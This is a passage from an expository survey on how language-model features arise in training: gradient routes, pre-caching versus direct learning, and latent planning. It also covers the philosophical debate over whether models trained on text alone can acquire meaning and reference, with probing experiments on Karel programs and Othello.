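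Waiting has a drawback, though, because each position has only a fixed number of layers. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) shows this with a task whose input is a list of random numbers. With probability $p$, the correct output at a position is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs, and otherwise it is the current input. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine at its own position in the first layer and add ten of them in the second. If it waits until the sum is needed, one layer has to compute ten sines at once.

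They compared normal training with myopic training, in which backpropagation can't carry error signals from one position to the activations at earlier ones. At $p = 0.01$, the normal model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Although a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed at that setting, the normal model still computed it in advance.

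### Three routes for credit

In the sentence "The keys are here, but the keys to the cabinet are not", a feature for plural nouns at the second "keys" hardly affects the prediction of the next word, "to", because "to" follows "key" about as readily as it follows "keys". Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal into three parts, depending on how it relates to one chosen activation, here the one at the second "keys".

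Direct learning is the signal from the next token that passes back through the activation. It trains the plural feature at the first "keys", because the next word is "are", but barely trains it at the second, where the next word is "to".

Wu and colleagues use the term "pre-caching" for the signal from later predictions that passes back through attention. For example, the error in predicting "are" after "cabinet" produces a training signal for the activation at the second "keys", where attention can read whether the subject is singular or plural.

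Circuit sharing refers to all the training signal that doesn't pass through the chosen activation. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so when predicting the first "are" trains them to mark the first "keys" as plural, they also mark the second "keys" as plural.

Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $\bar L_j$ be the same loss when backpropagation treats the activation at position $i$ as a constant, so that no signal passes back through it. Then

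$$\underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla \bar L_i}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla L_j - \nabla \bar L_j\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla \bar L_j}_{\text{shared}} \;=\; \nabla L.$$

The barred terms cancel, because positions before $i$ can't depend on the activation at $i$. The three parts always add up to the whole gradient.

Suppose a single weight sets the strength of the plural feature at every "keys". Raising it lowers the loss on the first "are" at a rate of 0.4 and on the second at a rate of 0.3, and has no effect on the loss on "to". For the second "keys", the direct part (from "to") is then 0, the pre-cached part (from the second "are") is 0.3, and the shared part (from the first "are") is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.07, even though "to", the word right after the second "keys", contributes nothing.

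To measure the routes over a whole training run, Rofin and colleagues first train a model and fit a linear probe $w$ for the feature. They then repeat the run with the same seed and data order. At each step they compute how far the feature's strength is from its value in the finished model,

$$R = \tfrac12\big(\langle w, r_t\rangle - \langle w, r^\star\rangle\big)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the current activation and $r^\star$ the final one. A route's influence is the amount by which its share of the updates reduces $R$, added up over training. Loss Change Allocation split the fall in loss among parameters in much the same way. Here the quantity to be split is the growth of a feature.

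### Training with a route removed

Rofin and colleagues also trained models without some of these routes. They used myopic training to remove pre-caching, and separate parameters for the two halves of the input to remove circuit sharing.

The toy tasks begin with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten that depend on them. In Majority, the second half repeats the most common token of the first half. In Conditioned Majority, it repeats the token that most often came right after "A". The model has to track which token is most common so far in Majority, and whether the previous token was "A" in Conditioned Majority, but neither helps predict the next token during the random half. The table gives accuracy on the first token of the second half.

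| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 99% |
| No circuit sharing | 100% | 100% |
| No pre-caching | 100% | 76% |
| Neither | 96% | 76% |

Conditioned Majority needs the same two-step mechanism as an induction head. A record of the previous token isn't directly useful at any position, so it can't arise through circuit sharing, and without pre-caching the mechanism can't form. Majority is easier because a single attention layer can count the tokens when the model has to give the answer. In both tasks, probes recovered the features least reliably from the random half when both pre-caching and circuit sharing were missing.

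#### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

The Othello model learns to predict legal moves from records of earlier moves. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on random games and called a square useful if flipping the disc on it would change the set of legal next moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each route's influence on the model's representation of the board. A positive number means the route helped build that representation.

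| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For the useless squares, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but influence through the other two routes is positive. Sharing contributes the most, which makes sense because a disc that doesn't matter now may determine which moves are legal at another point in a game. The useless squares get less training signal overall, and probes read them less accurately, especially in the deeper layers. This may help explain why other researchers found the model's representation of the board fragile.

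These numbers come from one training run of a small model. To save computation, the researchers measured only 16 central squares at every fourth move, and the results varied a lot over the course of a game. The exact share of each route is less certain than the finding that the three routes together build features for the useless squares less strongly.

#### Children's stories

In ordinary text, blocking pre-caching raised the loss substantially. Four-layer models trained on TinyStories reached an average loss over ten seeds of 2.53 nats with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 13 and 27 equally likely tokens, respectively.

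But the myopic models still learned simple syntax. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about as well on them as on the normal models, where direct learning influenced these features more than pre-caching did in every layer. This isn't a very demanding test, since many words in children's stories have only one likely part of speech. Only one of the tested features was an exception: how far into the original story a passage came from. The models saw only 64-token extracts, so they had to infer this from the content. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did, but it began to do so only partway through training.

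So pre-caching matters for something beyond simple syntax, but the experiment doesn't identify most of what was lost. A story's position is a fairly high-level property, but representing it falls far short of representing what happens in the story.

### What the finished Gemma 2 model shows

Repeating the training of a large model twice to follow its features is too expensive. For the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues therefore used interventions on the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, removed each one at the token where it was most active, and measured how much the predictions changed. If $d_1$ is the change in the prediction of the next token and $d_2, d_3, \ldots$ are the changes in the predictions after it, their measure is

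$$Q = \frac{d_2 + d_3 + \cdots}{d_1}.$$

Near the finished model, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.10 and later ones by 0.03 and 0.02, then $Q$ is about (0.03 + 0.02) / 0.10 = 0.5.

A feature for the article "An" had a $Q$ of 0.011, as we'd expect of a feature that mainly affects the next word. A feature for class and method definitions in code had a $Q$ of about 13,700. A ratio that large means removing the feature barely changed the next prediction. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common at both extremes. Code often requires a model to keep track of something, such as an open bracket, through many tokens that don't depend on it.

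This method covers only the region around the final parameters, so it can't reconstruct a feature's history. If direct learning built a feature early in training and that feature later served mainly distant predictions, it would still get a high $Q$. The ratio also doesn't measure circuit sharing. The researchers used language models to describe the features and sort the descriptions, so the link with code depends on those labels.

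### Useful later without being made for later

A probe can sometimes predict a word several tokens ahead. Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs hypothesis offers a simpler explanation than planning. It proposes that neighbouring predictions need similar information. After "The vet examined the", a feature for animals makes "dog" more likely as the next word, and it also helps predict "paw" and "fur" a few words later. Learning to predict the next word would be enough to produce that feature, and later positions could then use it.

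To test whether language models prepare for later words, researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch. The loss was 3.28 nats with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, which never trains an activation to help predict a later word, and 5.33 for a model that got no information from earlier positions. Access to earlier positions therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction. They also trained a model to predict only the next token, while a frozen copy of the normal model supplied the earlier activations. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later positions made the normal model only slightly worse at predicting the next token.

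The gap of 0.12 nats is much smaller than the 0.76 in Rofin and colleagues' stories experiment. The experiments use different models, texts and training lengths, and they block the training signal differently. Wu and colleagues stop later errors from reaching earlier activations, but still let them train the matrices that turn those activations into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the signal after the keys and values are computed, which also stops later errors from training these matrices. This makes it harder for the model to learn to use earlier positions at all, so the larger gap probably overstates the value of preparing for later words.

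Rofin and colleagues also found support for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. They trained linear maps to predict tokens several positions ahead and checked which features the maps used. Features with a high $Q$ contributed less to these predictions than features with a low $Q$. We would expect the opposite if pre-caching were the main reason the maps could predict later tokens. However, a high-$Q$ feature could still matter for later text without helping to predict any particular word.

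Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. When Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models further with each method, the gap between the methods grew with model size, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But in the checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter model, the immediate next token always contributed a larger part of the gradient than later tokens did.

#### Evidence of planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in fully trained models. They counted a model as planning only if it had a representation of a later word that both caused it to produce that word and shaped the words leading up to it. They gave models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five sizes they studied in detail, only the largest,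 with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Removing features for the planned word made that model choose "an" less often, and strengthening them in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made "an" more likely.

This counts as planning, but it doesn't require pre-caching. The next word, "an", depends on the word after it, so direct learning can train the feature for "accountant".

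Rhyming couplets need planning over a longer distance. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes could predict the rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the advantage of these probes over probes at the first word of the new line rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, a successful probe isn't enough to establish planning.

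Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts only weak pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it, and the model can then predict "accountant" easily. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers may reward planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In small models, most of what helps with later words seems to be a by-product of predicting the next one, while larger models do some real preparation.

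### Why a concept might become a direction

The routes explain why information gets into the activations but not why it so often lies along a direction. The loss doesn't require information to be represented linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit sequence perfectly without representing the belief states that way.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour representing concepts as directions. In their simple model of text, a unique combination of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines each token. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

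The language model gives each context a vector $f(x)$ and each token a vector $g(y)$, and their inner product is the token's score. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels in a ratio, so

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big).$$

If gender is independent of all other concepts, then in contexts that leave both gender and royalty open, the same ratio holds for "man" and "woman". King minus queen and man minus woman must then have the same inner product with each of these context vectors, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of them. Korchinski and colleagues' account of word analogies relies on independence in a similar way.

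Real concepts are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent. Some contexts fix gender, and the probability of a word of the other gender should then be zero. As in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, training then keeps pushing the scores apart. Let $\Delta$ be the vector of a female word minus that of its male counterpart, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the vectors of contexts that fix the gender as female and male. A simplified loss for one pair is

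$$e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta\cdot f_0}.$$

Gradient descent keeps lengthening $\Delta$, and the direction of $\Delta$ approaches a limit that depends only on $f_1$ and $f_0$. This limit is the same for every pair of words.

For example, let $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_0 = (-1, 0)$, and suppose the differences for two pairs start in opposite directions, at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Training changes only the first coordinate, which grows as $\ln(1 + 2t)$ for both. At time 9.5 this coordinate is about 3, and the cosine similarity between the differences has risen from −1 to 0.8. In this simplified case the alignment is slow, and the similarity doesn't reach 0.98 until about time 11,000. The random starting parts never disappear, but they become small relative to the first coordinate.

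The proof for this part holds the context vectors fixed and considers one concept at a time. If training also updates the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, the difference between the context vectors also lines up with the difference between the word vectors. Random vectors with many entries roughly meet these starting conditions.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In Meta's LLaMA-2, the alignment was much weaker, but differences for the same concept still pointed in more similar directions than differences for unrelated concepts, which were nearly at right angles to each other. The theory predicts this pattern, but so do other theories of linear features.

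*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also derives linear concepts from next-token prediction by working out which hidden concepts a predictor's representations can identify. *All or None* (2024) points out that Jiang and colleagues' explanation depends on assumptions about how text arises, and leaves open whether or why linear properties emerge.

Those assumptions are strong. Like Korchinski and colleagues' model, the theory gives each word one fixed list of yes-or-no properties. Like Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, it doesn't explain how a language model recognizes that two differently worded sentences fix the same concepts. In Jiang and colleagues' model, concepts affect the loss only through the next token, so it covers direct learning but not features that matter only for later words. Most importantly, it assumes that concepts produce the text. If they do, training can give them directions,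 but the proof can't establish that the directions in a real model correspond to concepts rather than to regular patterns in word use.

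## Whether predicting words can yield meaning: the two positions

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a concept is more than a regular pattern in word use. On the association view, a model trained only on text learns which words go together, and nothing in this training can connect the words to what they are about. On the concept view, much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and a model can learn those relations from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

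### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would keep moving from one definition to another without learning what any of them meant, and Harnad adds that reading all of Chinese literature would not help either.

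The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols can have meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting them. The words in a book, for example, have meaning only because people interpret them. Harnad proposed giving a system sensory detectors for a basic set of words. If it can recognize horses and stripes by sight, it can recognize its first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". So even on Harnad's account, a system can learn the meanings of most other words from text once some words are connected to the world.

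Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate arbitrary symbols by explicit rules. He thought neural networks that learn from sensory input could provide the missing detectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the same problem arises for networks that learn from text. A language model's vectors aren't arbitrary, because words with similar uses get similar vectors, but they seem to reflect only how tokens relate to other tokens.

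Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this worry into an argument about training data. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I.$$

Bender and Koller define meaning as the set of pairs $(e, i)$ of an expression and a communicative intent that it can evoke. For example, "Open the window!" goes with the speaker's wish that somebody open a certain window. Understanding means getting from $e$ to $i$. A model trained only on form gets a long list of $e$'s and no $i$'s, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation. They say the same about the relation between expressions and their standing meanings in a language, because standing meanings must also connect to something outside language, for instance by being true or false of the world.

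Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is the octopus test. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus can only send something that followed similar messages before, such as praise. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller argue that its earlier replies made sense only because A supplied the meaning.

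The story combines a claim about what is possible in principle with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they therefore changed the story so that A might never notice the switch. Many people would still feel that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, but they could no longer point to bad answers as support.

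Bender and Koller also argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies. But a network can learn a rule instead of memorizing a list of answers. The small networks that learned modular addition correctly answered sums that were not in their training data.

### What counts as form alone

The conclusion depends on the premise that the training data contain only form. Bender and Koller exempt models that train on reading comprehension questions, or on pairs of sentences with labels such as "entailed", because the labels specify relations of meaning. They also count photographs paired with text, and records of whether a conversation succeeded, as possible sources of grounding. Most chatbots are further trained on human ratings of their answers, and many models also train on images, so the argument applies most clearly to what a model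 learns from pretraining on text alone.

Even pretraining text may contain some information about meaning. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any record of the programs' output, and then has to run a program. They agree that this is unfair, and their point is that the training data lack what the task needs. But code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

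It isn't clear why the learner would need the tests to be marked. If a test file contains the assertion that add(2, 3) should equal 5, a model lowers its loss by predicting the 5, and gradient descent favours whatever computation produces it, even if the line is unmarked. Ordinary text also contains questions followed by answers and instructions followed by reports of what happened. If such passages count as partial grounding, the text that models train on is not pure form. But if they don't count because a written result is still only a string, Bender and Koller's conclusion would stand even if a model learned to run Java perfectly.

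Their treatment of translation raises the same difficulty. They concede that accurate translation learned from separate texts in two languages, without any paired sentences, would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. This is consistent, but a defender of their position could say the same about almost any other success.

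Bender and Koller also cite evidence that children don't learn language from passive exposure, including a finding that Dutch children who choose to watch German television still don't learn German. This is good evidence about children, who seem to need interaction with people, but weaker evidence about what a language model can learn from far more text than any child hears.

### Meaning as a place in a network

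Distributional semantics lies between the two views. It can be just a method for comparing words by their contexts, or it can be a theory that a word's relationships with other words determine its meaning, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Bender and Koller accept the method but reject the theory. They consider similarity between words a weak reflection of meaning, and they take "meaning is use" to refer to what people do with words in the world, not to where words appear in text. Patterns in text can differ from facts about the world, since most dogs have four legs but people rarely write "four-legged dog".

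Conceptual role semantics also explains meaning by relations, but these are relations between concepts, based on the part each one plays in thinking. The philosopher Ned Block's example is $f = ma$. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them, and most people who use it know little about what the terms ultimately refer to. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that categories depend on background theories in a similar way. "Prime numbers or apples" seems an absurd category until we learn that it lists things to talk about with Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm.

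In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use this theory to defend language models. They first argue that reference doesn't determine meaning. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although it can't refer to anything. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing that. We can also imagine postage stamps made of glass, larger than a house or purely digital. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it so that a letter gets delivered, so the concept of a stamp depends on those of payment, letters and delivery.

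If they are right, people can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or loss. Piantadosi and Hill expect text to reveal the right relations because human concepts produced it, just as people can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also cite work on dynamical systems in which researchers reconstructed the shape of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single quantity. For example, a record of a pendulum's position over time is enough to work out its speed. The comparison makes it harder to argue that text contains too little information, but it is only an analogy. Text comes from millions of people with different purposes, and no theorem guarantees that a learner can recover their concepts from it.

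Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words but not others. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but people also used the word "water" meaningfully before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that language models have fully human concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports their position with evidence that relations among concepts in language models resemble human ones, though it acknowledges gaps in real-world grounding and abstract reasoning.

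### Can a conceptual role fix reference?

Showing that reference isn't the whole of meaning doesn't show that a model can do without it. Piantadosi and Hill go further and write that having the right relationships lets you determine what a word refers to. The circle of seasons from the theory of word statistics shows the difficulty. Only the distances between seasons mattered there, so if we move every label one place, and "winter" now stands for spring, "spring" for summer and so on, all the relations stay the same. In general, if a relabelling $\pi$ satisfies

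$$R(a, b) = R(\pi(a), \pi(b))$$

for every pair of items, then the relations $R$ can't determine which labelling is correct. Links to "snow" and "beach" would rule out the shifted labels, but only if something already fixes what "snow" and "beach" refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general objection that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world.

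Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment makes a similar point about people. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets drew the same inferences from the word "water", but it referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses this example to argue that inferences alone don't determine reference.

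Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, apply the objection to logical words, which are the best case for conceptual role. "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. An electronic AND gate has the same structure, with voltages instead of truth values. Even the label "AND" depends on interpretation, because the same gate computes "or" if low voltage stands for "true". Piantadosi and Hill can answer that a model connects "and" to "true", "false" and many other words, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask what determines how those words are interpreted.

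Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine English*, a language with the grammar and statistics of English but wildly different meanings. They argue that a model trained on English* would have the same weights as one trained on English. This is correct if the texts are identical, because gradient descent uses only the text. But the meanings probably couldn't differ so wildly. If "rain" meant toasters, people would be unlikely to write that rain fills reservoirs. What people write depends on how things behave, so the text probably rules out most interpretations except those like Twin Earth's, where words refer to different things that behave in much the same way. Human inferences don't rule out those interpretations either. So reference needs something besides conceptual role, but a model might have that too.

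### Grounding through the people who wrote the text

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word refers to something through the history of its use. In their example, Luke reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete and sends this sentence to a friend. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved it. Although Luke knows nothing else about Peano, he has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would have said nothing. Luke's sentence is about Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. In the same way, people can refer to elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart.

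A language model's training text also consists of words with such histories, because people who had contact with the world wrote it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this indirect grounding may be enough for the model's words to refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense.

Even if they are right, little follows about a model's features. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model's words might likewise refer to things even if none of its internal directions represented a concept.

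Another difficulty is that reference may require an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this account of reference, held that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as those they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that an inherited causal link might not be enough unless learning or selection has given the model's states a function that involves the world. Mandelkern and Linzen think any intention required must be very slight.

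Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even slight intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think a model has no such intention: it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the context requires, its training rewards only predicting tokens, and it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

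The claim about vectors is true only of the input embedding. In later layers, the vectors for the two kinds of bat can differ, as they do for the two senses of "May". Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definitions of implicit belief and intention are also easier for models to meet than their title suggests. They describe an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to things and vary with their properties, and an implicit intention as a connection from such units to behaviour. Researchers can use probes to look for the units and interventions to test the connection.

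Others accept that text carries some grounding from its writers but disagree about what the model contributes. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. On its account, people have already given the text its meaning, and models can only lose some of that meaning, for example by producing falsehoods. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of co-occurrence, if they have the right causes, may be all the grounding a model needs. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues more cautiously that if models can refer at all, they will do so through the relations among their representations.

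Coelho Mollo and Millière want a more direct link to the world than the history of words provides. They hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of carrying it through learning or selection. Without such a function, the state could never be wrong. They argue that fine-tuning with human feedback can give some language models the required history of learning or selection.

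### Why statistics and meaning need not be rivals

The phrase "only statistics" describes how a model learns, so it doesn't rule out that the model has learned meaning. Suppose a story says that Ana had seven coins, spent three and was left with four. A model could predict "four" because it was trained on many similar sentences, or because it has learned to subtract. Gradient descent would have used the statistics of text in both cases. A model can learn how things in the world are related from these statistics. For example, co-occurrence counts can be used to put the months in order, because the calendar affects what people write.

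But this doesn't show that a model has learned any concepts. A model that had learned only associations would also have learned from statistics, and it would make many of the same predictions. So we need to know which computation the model learned. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick thinks studies of models' representations should settle the question, rather than thought experiments alone.

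Not everyone accepts that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that externalists take meaning to depend on things like bodily action and participation in social life, which predicting text doesn't provide. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories based on inference require some interaction with the world. No discovery about a text-only model's features could persuade someone who defines meaning this way. The disagreement about what such a model has learned is easier to test.

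### Where the two views predict different things

If a model has a concept, its representation of that concept should stay much the same when the wording or language changes. For instance, the two sentences about a shop closing down should have representations close to each other and to that of a French sentence with the same content. The representation should also change when the content changes but the words don't, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Similar vectors for synonyms are weak evidence that a model has a concept, because a model that had learned only co-occurrence statistics would have them too.

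A model that understands a text should also keep track of the situation the text describes. Suppose a story begins, "The key was in the drawer. Ana put it in her bag and left the house." The model should represent the key as outside the house, although the story doesn't state this and the words "key" and "drawer" often appear together. Bender and Koller's Java test requires the same ability. For example, after the lines x = 3 and x = x + 2, the value of x is 5, a number that doesn't appear in either line.

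The model also has to use what it represents, and a probe can't show that it does. If researchers change only the model's representation of the key's location, from the bag to the drawer, its answers about where the key is, whether Ana has it and whether she can unlock the door should all change to match. Conceptual role semantics depends on this result in particular, because a concept's role consists of what it does. If the intervention only made the word "drawer" more likely, the representation would look more like an association.

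Consistency is another test. A model that represents Lyon as south of Paris should agree that Paris is north of Lyon and reject the claim that Lyon is north of Paris. Frequent contradictions would support Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Some of the variation they describe comes from choosing output tokens at random, so it's better to compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer. People contradict themselves too, so the fair standard is how consistently people answer the same questions.

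Knowledge tied to the senses needs a more careful test, because both sides expect a text-only model to have gaps there. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, so a model's failure to match "crimson" to a colour sample would do little to settle the dispute. Researchers can learn more by giving the model a few colour words with their samples, coded as numbers, and testing it on the rest. If the model has learned only loose associations between colour words, the examples should help it little with other colours. If it has already learned how the colours relate to each other, a few examples should be enough for it to place the rest, just as naming two neighbouring seasons on the circle determines the other two.

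## Experiments that test whether features track meaning

Associations between words explain much of what a language model does, so a useful experiment has to look for cases they can't explain. Computer programs and board games suit early experiments because fixed rules determine what each text means, and researchers can keep the facts they test for out of the training text.

### A robot whose path the text leaves out

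In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text contains five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 of these texts, using only next-token prediction.

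The pairs of grids serve the same purpose as the unit tests in Bender and Koller's Java example, except that nobody built this model to recognize tests. The text also never shows the robot's position partway through a program.

By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. To test whether its activations tracked the robot's state as it wrote, Jin and Rinard recorded them at each instruction and averaged them over the layers. They then trained probes to predict which way the robot was facing, its position relative to the starting square, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The combined accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe, and 79.1% and 82.3% for two small neural networks.

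The timing also suggests a link between tracking the robot and writing correct programs. The share of the model's programs that were correct rose from about 10% halfway through training to 25% at the three-quarter mark, and then to over 90%. During the second half of training, this share and the probes' accuracy rose together closely ($R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.90).

### What the probe could work out for itself

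These numbers could also arise if the activations contain only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far. A probe trained on the right answers could then learn to run the program itself, and its accuracy would reflect the probe's computation rather than the model's.

The usual control, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, gives each word a random label and checks how well a probe can learn the labels. It doesn't help here because random robot positions can't be computed from a list of instructions, so even a probe that had been running the real program could score low on them.

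Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the instructions. They took the programs the model had written and reran them under two new sets of rules. The first swapped left and right turns. The second gave each instruction a different effect, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They then trained new probes to predict the new paths from the original activations. If the activations encode only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the old ones.

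| Probe | Real rules | Left and right exchanged | Every instruction reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Smaller network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case. Swapping left and right gives the fairer comparison, because a mirrored program is as hard to run as the original. In the other version, four of the five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the original, so its direction changes more often, and this alone could lower the scores. The drop for the mirrored rules is small, as we'd expect if the model represents the real path, because a probe can often get the mirrored path by reflecting the real one.

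The control is imperfect, though, because the prompt includes the final grids, which come from the real rules. Activations that merely recorded those grids would help the original probes more than the new ones, which could account for part of the difference.

Associations with individual instructions aren't enough to determine the robot's position, because "move, turn left, move" and "turn left, move, move" contain the same instructions but leave the robot on different squares. There are also nearly ten million possible programs of ten instructions, far more than the model saw. To get the position from associations, the model would have to combine the effects of the instructions in order. That is the same as running the program, so an association account that included it would no longer differ from the concept view. The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether the model uses what it represents,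 because Jin and Rinard changed the rules for the probes but didn't change the robot's position inside the model and check whether it wrote a different program.

### Editing the Othello board

Earlier work on the game of Othello included a test of whether features track meaning. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained the original Othello model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the model could have been exploiting superficial statistics of the lists or keeping an internal record of the board.

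Non-linear probes could read the board from the activations, but linear probes did poorly. The researchers then edited the activations to match a different board, and the model's next moves generally fitted the edited board. Statistics of move lists alone don't predict this, because the list in the model's input hadn't changed and still led to the original board.

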